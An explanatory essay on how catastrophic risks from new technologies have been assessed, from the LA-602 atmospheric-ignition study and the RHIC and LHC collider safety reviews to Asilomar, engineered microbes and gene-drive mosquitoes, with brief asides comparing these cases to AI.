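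The ratio of loss to gain, called the "safety factor", stayed above 1 at every temperature, so the reaction would always die out. But it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

A margin of 1.6 is thin, but it applies at a temperature that no bomb comes near. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees, more than 10,000 times lower than that. A bomb that could reach the dangerous range would have to fill more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a hot region that large, X-rays would collide with fast electrons on the way out and carry off extra energy, which would widen the margin.

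The three physicists also considered hydrogen in steam rising from the sea, and further reactions set off by the fragments of the first ones. Neither changed the result. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way. Because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

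In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found fusion less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even a 20-million-megaton bomb could ignite the oceans only if seawater contained 20 times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as it does.

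LA-602 omitted one reaction, in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the air. This reaction could not cause a runaway fire, because it stops when the bomb's neutrons run out.

### "Three in a million"

The number that many accounts give for the risk of igniting the atmosphere comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

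Nobody has found such a calculation. LA-602 contains no probability, and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), cannot see how anyone could have derived one from it. Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

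It is also unclear whether Compton said it. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did, because he would surely have corrected such a damaging misquotation. Either way, the figure is a recollection in a magazine and should not count as a risk estimate.

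In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, cited the number as an actual probability. Bethe replied that ignition was not a matter of probabilities because it was "simply impossible". A 2025 news story, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives the number as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than the original.

### Collisions that nature has already made

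In 1999 some members of the public feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might destroy the Earth. It would collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek had called a disaster "not plausible", but press coverage continued. Brookhaven appointed Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

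The reviewers published a revised version of their findings as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They considered three ways in which the machine might destroy the world:

1. It might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10²² times too weak to matter.
2. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into another. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything.
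3. The collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

For the second and third dangers they relied partly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with each other and with planets for billions of years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing that by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would destroy space as we know it.

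The Moon's survival provided similar evidence on strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times. The reviewers' formula for how the number of cosmic rays falls with energy implies that roughly 10²² of those collisions were as energetic as RHIC's.

Evidence from cosmic-ray collisions has a great advantage over theory, because the collisions involve every process that physics allows, including those nobody has discovered. A theorist has to list every process that might matter, and the ozone forecasts of the 1970s went wrong because they left out reactions on cloud particles. If the natural collisions match the artificial ones in all the ways that matter, we can use them to judge the risk without knowing what might go wrong.

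But whatever a cosmic ray produces when it hits the Moon keeps moving fast and may break up before it settles, while the products of a head-on collision between two collider beams can be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at collisions between two cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas from which stars form and later destroy the stars in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which puts the chance of a disaster at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year.

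This argument also has a gap. If strangelets decayed after, say, a millionth of a second, those made in space would vanish long before reaching a star, but those made at Brookhaven might reach nearby matter in time. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for such flaws but noted that they do not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more basic problem. People can exist only where no such disaster has happened, so they would find the Earth intact even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date the Earth formed. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, so Tegmark and Bostrom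 concluded that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year. Over RHIC's planned ten years, that limit is still tiny, but it is more than 10²⁴ times higher than the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

#### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was preparing to start near Geneva in 2008, raised the question of black holes again. Some newer theories allowed gravity to become strong at very short distances, so that the LHC might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built an argument in three layers, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

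1. Several different theories imply that such black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they did not decay, those made by cosmic rays would probably carry electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth. The Earth's survival would then show that they are harmless.
3. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, cosmic-ray black holes might fly straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to catch them. In theories where a black hole could eat the Earth quickly, it would also destroy these stars long before the ages that astronomers observe.

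The third layer also avoids most of the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised, because people would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs had been disappearing.

All these comparisons depend on some assumptions about physics. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) assumes that special relativity holds for cosmic rays. It also notes that its count of natural collisions would fall if the most energetic cosmic rays were heavy nuclei instead of single protons. For iron, the count would be roughly 56 times lower, which matters little when natural collisions outnumber the LHC's by a wide margin.

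### How small is small enough?

Kent's main criticism of the RHIC reviews was about how the reviewers had judged what risk was acceptable. He multiplied their upper bounds on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion. For the ten-year run, Dar and his colleagues' main bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives at most 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven committee's most cautious bound of 10⁻⁵ gives at most 60,000. Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits, not forecasts, but few people would approve a physics experiment if such a limit were the only evidence of its safety.

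Some of the original reassurances were wrong. Dar and his colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 1 over that period, so it does not rule out a catastrophe. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven committee described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent compared these bounds with the rules that protect the public from radiation. He calculated that, to be consistent with those rules, the risk of destroying the world should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations. He wanted governments to agree on such limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and to consult experts who have no stake in the experiment.

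The committee withdrew the reassurances. In their revised paper, Jaffe and colleagues decline to set an acceptable limit on the risk and base their argument on theory. A dangerous strangelet could be produced only if four conditions held, each of which specialists consider unlikely: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, a collision can make them, and they carry negative charge. The paper adds that any bound can be avoided by making sufficiently bad assumptions about physics, and that the assumptions that would invalidate the cosmic-ray evidence do not make strangelets more likely.

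This is a good answer to whether RHIC was dangerous, but a weaker one to Kent's complaint about procedure. He accepts that relying on theory may be defensible, but as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Kent later corrected a numerical error of his own, a risk bound given as 1 in 5,000 in the published version of his paper.

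### What if the argument is wrong?

Mangano once spoke in a talk at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at the same university, explained why such numbers can mislead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the condition that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

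P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose an assessor puts the risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The first term is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk.

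Nearly all of the total comes from the second term. The total would still be one in a million if the assessor had put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰, or had called it "simply impossible", as Bethe did about igniting the atmosphere.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Physicists may be more careful, but the analysis of strangelets in space takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

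#### Is the last term just a guess?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues agree that people have very little idea what value to give it. It also makes an enormous difference. With a stated risk of one in a billion, the formula gives:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
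| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues reply by asking how small the unknown second term would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the term must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must then be under 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a chance that low without further argument.

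A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, though, and for most disasters of this kind there are other reasons to think the risk is small. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument, repaired it, and still concluded that the risk was very small. P(X|not A) is the risk that a sensible person would see without the argument in question. If the evidence from the Moon were worthless, a dangerous strangelet would still have to meet four conditions. Even if each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 10,000, well below 0.15%.

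So the last term is a judgement, but assessors can give reasons for it. The formula is little use for producing a final number, and Ord and colleagues say that their figures are illustrations. It does show that lowering an already tiny estimate achieves nothing, and that assessors should instead look for errors and ask what would protect us if the main argument failed.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

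The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses readily, when hit by a neutron. They treated lithium-7 as inert, but the fastest neutrons in the explosion split it too, which made more tritium and released further neutrons. According to Ord and colleagues, this neglected reaction contributed most of the energy.

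The designers were leading experts who knew the relevant theory and what was at stake. Their arithmetic may have been perfect, but their model left out a reaction. Ord and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from errors in calculation, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, and from errors in theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, for example, was too low partly because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats rock. Rechecking the arithmetic catches only errors in calculation.

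Castle Bravo's yield was roughly two to four times the prediction, which gives a sense of how large an expert's error can be. An error of that size would have eliminated LA-602's margin of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the 10,000-fold gap between the temperature a bomb produces and the temperature at which the margin becomes thin. Castle Bravo is a single case, though, and people remember it because it went wrong. The prediction was also of the most likely yield, whereas LA-602 tried to establish a limit using pessimistic assumptions.

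### What makes a bounding argument strong?

A wide safety margin protects against undiscovered errors if it is measured in the right quantity. Assessments of nuclear winter have no such margin for a small war, because plausible amounts of soot could cause anything from almost no cooling to a worldwide famine.

The mechanism also has to be understood well enough to set a limit. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could set one because any nuclear fire in air must gain energy faster than it loses it. An argument from this energy balance is safer than one from a list of known reactions, because a reaction missing from the list would still have to overcome the same losses. Few harms can be reduced to a single balance, and it is doubtful that those from AI can.

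When the mechanism is uncertain, a safety argument can rest on a natural precedent instead. The precedent must match the new activity in every way that matters, and any catastrophe it caused must have been visible to us. Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon meet the second requirement better than the first, because their debris moves faster than a collider's. Collisions on white dwarfs come closer to meeting both.

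Checking an argument reduces the chance that it is flawed, but only if the checks can fail separately. Suppose three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. If all three also depend on one assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three are wrong rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth argument with the same assumption would hardly reduce that chance.

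The same applies to the people who do the checking. The Brookhaven committee had the right expertise, but Wilczek had already said in public that a disaster was not plausible, and Jack Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at the same laboratory, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). Ord and colleagues suggest having a second team argue that the danger is real, with the two teams criticising each other in turn. The experimenters who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge had no reason to hope for a reassuring answer, because nobody had told them what question their measurements were meant to answer.

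## How are engineered organisms assessed before they are released?

Assessors of an engineered organism compare how fast it multiplies with how fast it dies. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made a similar comparison in LA-602, where they asked whether a nuclear fire in air would gain energy faster than it lost it.

A population grows if each organism leaves, on average, more than one descendant that survives to reproduce, and shrinks towards extinction if it leaves fewer than one. After 50 generations, an average of 1.1 surviving descendants multiplies the population by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, while an average of 0.9 reduces it to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of its original size.

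A short trial can easily miss the difference between a population that grows by 10% each generation and one that shrinks by 10%. After three generations, the first is at 133% of its starting size and the second at 73%, and many wild populations vary more than that with the weather. The time needed also depends on how quickly the species reproduces. Fifty generations take 50 years for an annual crop, about four years for a mosquito that breeds every month, and 50 days for a bacterium that divides once a day. The German ecologist Ingo Kowarik studied 184 foreign trees and shrubs that spread in Brandenburg and found that they first spread an average of 147 years after they were introduced.

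Chance also matters while the population is small. For example, a bacterium with a 55% chance of dividing in two and a 45% chance of dying first leaves 1.1 descendants on average. If one such cell escapes, its line has an 82% chance of dying out. If ten escape, the chance that all ten lines die out is 13%. So when the organisms from a small leak die out, that is weak evidence that those from a larger leak would too.

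### What decides which side an organism falls on

Food, temperature, predators and competitors all affect the number of surviving descendants, so the same strain can be above the threshold in one place and below it in another. Engineering often lowers that number, because the organism uses energy to make a protein that doesn't help it. Living in a laboratory can lower it too. K-12, the strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that most geneticists use, came from a patient in 1922 and has lived on laboratory food ever since. When volunteers swallowed it in the 1970s, it disappeared from their guts within days.

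An organism far below the threshold of one offspring per cell is much safer than one just below it, because evolution can bring an organism back above the threshold. A population averaging 0.9 offspring per cell eventually dies out, but a million escaped cells produce about 10 million cells in total, including the original million. If one cell in 10 million carries a mutation that lifts it above the threshold, assessors should expect about one such mutant. At 0.5 offspring per cell, the same escape produces only 2 million cells, and the expected number of mutants falls to 0.2.

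A gene can also outlive the organism that carried it into the wild. Bacteria pass each other plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves, so an inserted gene may end up in a hardier species. Assessors have to consider the threshold for the gene as well as for the organism.

### The pause and the rules from Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the experiment. By 1974 joining DNA from different species had become much easier. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic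 resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and researchers seem to have kept to it.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how work could resume. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that researchers should design containment into every experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment.

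| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened host bacteria | unsorted DNA fragments from mammals |
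| High | airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts | some work with genes that could make a bacterium more dangerous |

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA ruled out some experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

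The participants admitted that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they started with stricter rules than they expected to need and relaxed them as evidence came in. CFCs, by contrast, were used openly from the start and restricted only after there was evidence of harm. But even with strict initial rules, assessors cannot match containment to a risk if they have overlooked the pathway that leads to it.

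#### Bacteria built to die

The participants put most trust in biological barriers: bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not move to another host. They thought these barriers could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but only if researchers tested them rigorously first.

Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, built the best-known strain, χ1776. It could not make a component of its cell wall, so it should have burst unless the laboratory supplied that component. Early versions survived without it by coating themselves in a slimy sugar, so Curtiss had to remove that ability too. An assessment based only on theory would have approved those early versions.

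The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the idea into a numerical standard in 1976. In a weakened strain of this class, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA, either by surviving or by passing the DNA on, under laboratory conditions meant to resemble the outside world. A dense culture contains about a billion cells per millilitre, so a 100-millilitre flask that met the standard could still yield 1,000 survivors and a 10-litre vat 100,000. The standard limits how many cells initially survive outdoors, but it does not address whether they would then multiply.

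#### What Asilomar left out

The conference participants wrote that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive in nature, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder their survival. Many of the people doing the experiments were also new to handling dangerous microbes. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes them as largely biochemists, with less experience of biological risk than microbiologists.

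The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The participants expected large-scale use in industry and farming to raise serious problems eventually, but they proposed rules for laboratories and did not work out how to assess organisms intended for release.

### Giving the feared harm its best chance

Berg postponed his experiment over fears that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA might infect people with the virus. NIH scientists tested this with a worst-case experiment, a contained test designed to make the feared harm as likely as possible to appear. Time's *Doomsday* reports that NIH first planned to do such work in a sealed trailer behind a barbed-wire fence in Bethesda. The team eventually used a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former germ-warfare base, after a local resident failed to stop the experiment in court.

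Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin published the results in *Science* in 1979. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny dose infects a mouse, and infected mice make antibodies that a blood test can detect. They inserted all of the virus's DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*. None of the mice they fed or injected with the live bacteria became infected.

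A negative result is informative only if the test could have come out positive. When the team cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid and injected it alone, it did infect mice, so the DNA was intact and the blood test worked. Large doses also made the result stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 mice receive a billion bacteria each and none becomes infected. At 95% confidence, the chance of infection could still be as high as 10% per mouse, but no more than about one in 10 billion per bacterium.

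In the companion experiments, the researchers used a bacterial virus to carry two copies of polyoma DNA joined end to end. The injected material did infect some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that year that cloning had therefore opened a new route of infection. They had a point, but the new route was much less efficient than the virus's usual one.

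NIH had begun to relax its rules before the polyoma results appeared. By then, specialists in gut infections had met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by accident. The polyoma results strengthened the case for relaxing the rules further, and in 1980 NIH moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest level of containment. This was reasonable with respect to the risk of infection by a cloned virus, but the mouse experiments provided little evidence about other harms, such as a bacterium that made an active hormone inside the gut.

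### Bacteria against frost

When Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at Berkeley proposed to release an engineered microbe, NIH had already approved field trials of a few engineered crop plants, including maize at Stanford in 1981. They chose *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common leaf bacterium that carries a protein on which ice forms at about −2°C. Without such bacteria, water on and in a plant can stay liquid a few degrees below that, so the plant can survive a light frost undamaged. Lindow and Panopoulos deleted the gene for the protein and planned to spray the "ice-minus" bacteria on young potato plants, so that these bacteria would occupy the leaves before ordinary *P. syringae* arrived.

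After NIH approved a field trial on potatoes in 1983, critics raised possible effects far from the field. Wind carries *P. syringae* into clouds, where its protein can help ice crystals form, and many raindrops begin as ice. The ecologist Eugene Odum asked whether rainfall might change if ice-minus bacteria, which lack the protein, widely displaced ordinary ones.

The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies sued, and in 1984 a federal judge halted the trial and barred NIH from approving other releases. In 1985 the appeals court lifted the broader ban but kept the trial on hold until there was an adequate environmental assessment. It ruled that NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria would spread, but it did not find the trial dangerous.

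The Environmental Protection Agency took over the reviews because a bacterium used to prevent frost damage counts as a pesticide under American law. In April 1987 the company Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed ice-minus bacteria on strawberries in Brentwood, California, in the first authorised field release of a genetically engineered microbe. Lindow's potato trial at Tulelake followed within days. Protesters pulled up plants at both sites. Monitors found few of the bacteria outside the plots, and the treated potatoes suffered less frost damage.

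Neither trial could test the effect on rain, because a potato field does not supply enough bacteria to change a cloud. The best reassurance came from competition experiments, in which ice-minus bacteria had no advantage over their parent strain. They could keep a leaf if they colonized it first, but could not displace bacteria already there. *P. syringae* without the ice protein also occurs naturally and had not become dominant.

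Later work on clouds gives Odum's concern some support but largely weakens it. In 2008 Brent Christner and colleagues reported finding biological particles that trigger freezing in fresh snow from several continents. Two years later Corinna Hoose and colleagues used a global model to estimate that such particles account for at most 0.6% of simulated ice formation. Regional effects could be larger. Nobody had these estimates in 1987, and the approval rested on the bacteria's inability to spread.

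### A warning that outran its evidence

In the 1990s, researchers at Oregon State University studied a soil bacterium, *Klebsiella planticola*, that others had engineered to turn crop waste into alcohol. They grew wheat in small containers of sandy soil. The wheat died in soil with the engineered strain but survived in soil with the parent strain and in soil with neither strain. Michael Holmes, Elaine Ingham and two colleagues published the experiment in 1999.

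Ingham told New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification in 2001 that a release might have destroyed plant life on land. Other scientists pointed out that one paper she cited did not exist in the form she gave and that, contrary to her suggestion, US regulators had not approved a field trial. She apologised for errors in her evidence.

The warning would be correct only if the strain killed plants in ordinary soils, outcompeted the microbes already living there and kept doing both across the world. The experiment supported only the first condition, and only in one kind of soil. Making alcohol uses a bacterium's energy, and other soil microbes consume alcohol. The experiment was still somewhat useful for screening, because tests in soil without plants would have missed the dead wheat. A second test in other soils would have been a sensible response.

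### Release in steps

The European Union's Directive 2001/18 governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Its preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers reduce containment and increase scale gradually, and only if earlier steps show that the next one is safe enough. This is staged release, a term AI developers also use for opening a model to the public in steps.

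1. Developers study the organism in a closed laboratory, under a separate directive on contained use. They learn whether the change is stable and what it does to the organism.
2. They move it to a greenhouse or enclosure, where it meets soil, insects or wild relatives behind a barrier.
3. They apply to a national authority for a field trial, with an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The assessment has to cover indirect and delayed effects as well as immediate ones.
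4. They apply to sell it across the EU. The first consent lasts at most ten years, and the seller must keep monitoring.

Staged release works only if harm shows up before the next step begins and people can end the trial. People can end a maize trial in most of Europe because farmers can destroy the plants and no wild relatives grow nearby to breed with them. Parts of Spain and France are exceptions because teosinte, a wild relative that can cross with maize, grows there as a weed in maize fields. The European Food Safety Authority assessed this case in 2016.

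Creeping bentgrass, a perennial used on golf courses, proved much harder to contain. In 2002 the Scotts company planted about 160 hectares of a herbicide-resistant variety in Oregon under a trial permit. Environmental Protection Agency scientists found that its pollen had fertilised test plants 21 kilometres away, and a windstorm scattered seed in 2003. The grass established itself outside the trial area, and the company could not remove all of it. Scotts paid a penalty of $500,000 in 2007.

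### Gene drives

A gene drive is an inherited genetic change designed to spread through a population. Normally a mosquito passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. In the most common design, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

This takes the gene across the replication threshold even when it harms its carriers. While a gene is rare in a stable population, the number of carriers changes each generation by roughly

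growth factor = 2 × share of offspring that inherit it × carriers' relative success in breeding

Suppose a gene cuts breeding success by 40%. With ordinary inheritance, the number of carriers changes by a factor of 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 each generation, so the gene has almost vanished after 20 generations. With a gene drive that passes the gene to 95% of offspring, the factor is 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.14, and the number of carriers grows about 14-fold over the same period. In Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix*, the entomologist Krystal Birungi says that selection removes changes that do not benefit the mosquito, so without a drive, people would have to release large numbers of mosquitoes.

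Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. Its main design disrupts a gene called *doublesex* and sterilises females that inherit the change from both parents. While the drive is rare, few females inherit two copies, so selection does little to slow its spread. The population collapses only after the drive is common. In laboratory cages it eliminated the mosquitoes within 11 generations. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports later year-long tests in large cages, and a version from December 2025 that also produces mostly males.

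A population can also evolve resistance to a drive. A mutation where the enzyme cuts will block the drive, and carriers of the mutation then have more offspring than their neighbours. The designers chose *doublesex* partly because most mutations at the target would themselves make females sterile. No resistance took hold in the cages, but a wild population is much larger and so has more chances to produce a mutation that blocks the drive and leaves females fertile.

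#### When the trial is the release

Staged release works only if a field trial has a smaller effect than full use. With a drive above the threshold, a few escaped insects may be enough to start its full spread. In 2018 Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues modelled existing drive designs and found that small releases would often spread to most neighbouring populations, even where some animals were resistant. Esvelt, who had helped to invent the technique, later regretted suggesting that such drives might be suitable for conservation.

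The US National Academies proposed a phased pathway in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), adapting guidance from the World Health Organization:

- Phase 0: preparing the research, including early talks with the public and regulators
- Phase 1: laboratory studies
- Phase 2: field-based research, in confined or isolated conditions
- Phase 3: staged release into the environment
- Phase 4: surveillance after release

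The committee found too little evidence to support any release at that time but favoured further laboratory work and tightly controlled field trials. It also wanted assessors to trace chains of cause and effect through an ecosystem and estimate the probability of each link, which the usual American environmental review does not require. The pathway is weakest between phases 2 and 3, because an outdoor cage can tear and a boat can carry a mosquito off an island. Starting open-air research on a self-sustaining drive may therefore amount to releasing it, so most of the evidence has to come from cages, models and comparisons with existing species. Those comparisons become weaker the less an organism resembles existing species, and are weakest for mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules and discussed in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

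Target Malaria tests its modified mosquitoes in small cages, then in large indoor spaces that imitate natural conditions, and also uses mathematical models, according to NewsGhana's *Inside the science*. Its researchers compare the lifespan, biting and insecticide resistance of modified and ordinary mosquitoes. These tests can find a fault in the insect, but they cannot include the birds, fish, bats and competing mosquitoes that would respond if the species disappeared from a region.

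#### Designs that run out

Engineers can make field trials possible again by designing genetic changes that fade from the population. The British company Oxitec has released male mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills their daughters young. Their sons survive and pass the gene to half their offspring, but the daughters that inherit it die, so the gene becomes rarer after releases stop. Esvelt's group proposed a "daisy-chain" drive with several parts, each of which makes the next more likely to be inherited. Nothing drives the first part, so it disappears through ordinary inheritance, and the other parts then stop spreading. Other designs spread only once carriers make up a large share of a population, so the change should die out if only a few carriers migrate to a new population.

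A strain engineered to die out can still leave DNA in the wild population. Oxitec released an earlier strain of mosquito in Jacobina, Brazil, from 2013 to 2015. Benjamin Evans and colleagues found that between 10 and 60% of the mosquitoes they sampled carried some ordinary DNA from the released strain, because a few offspring had survived and bred. The engineered gene had not become established, so the design had worked roughly as intended, but the term "self-limiting" did not cover the rest of the genome. The journal's editors later attached a note of concern about how the paper presented its findings.

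These designs also need larger, repeated releases, which cost more. A trial of one can show how far mosquitoes travel and whether people can monitor them, but not what happens over decades when a drive does not fade.

### Africa and the biodiversity treaty in late 2026

Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, and Target Malaria hopes to hold a field trial by 2030. Reuters' *Scientists release sterile mosquitoes in Burkina to fight malaria* described a 2019 release of about 5,000 sterile males in Burkina Faso as a gene drive, which must be a mistake, since sterile males have no offspring to inherit one. The release was an early step meant to build skills and public trust before releasing anything that could spread.

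Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that it had complied with national law since 2012. Scientists in Uganda are studying a strain that produces up to 95% males in the laboratory. It has no gene drive and remains in containment, according to Pulse Uganda's *Ugandan scientists create new sterile mosquito breed to fight malaria*. Researchers in Tanzania have made modified mosquitoes that block malaria parasites taken from local patients, and these have also stayed indoors.

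Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because the loss of mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects. Delay also does harm, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, argues that African countries should assess the evidence and make the decision themselves. He also asks who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release. It would probably be impossible to stop a self-sustaining gene drive unless a second drive could overwrite the first, and nobody has tested that in the wild.

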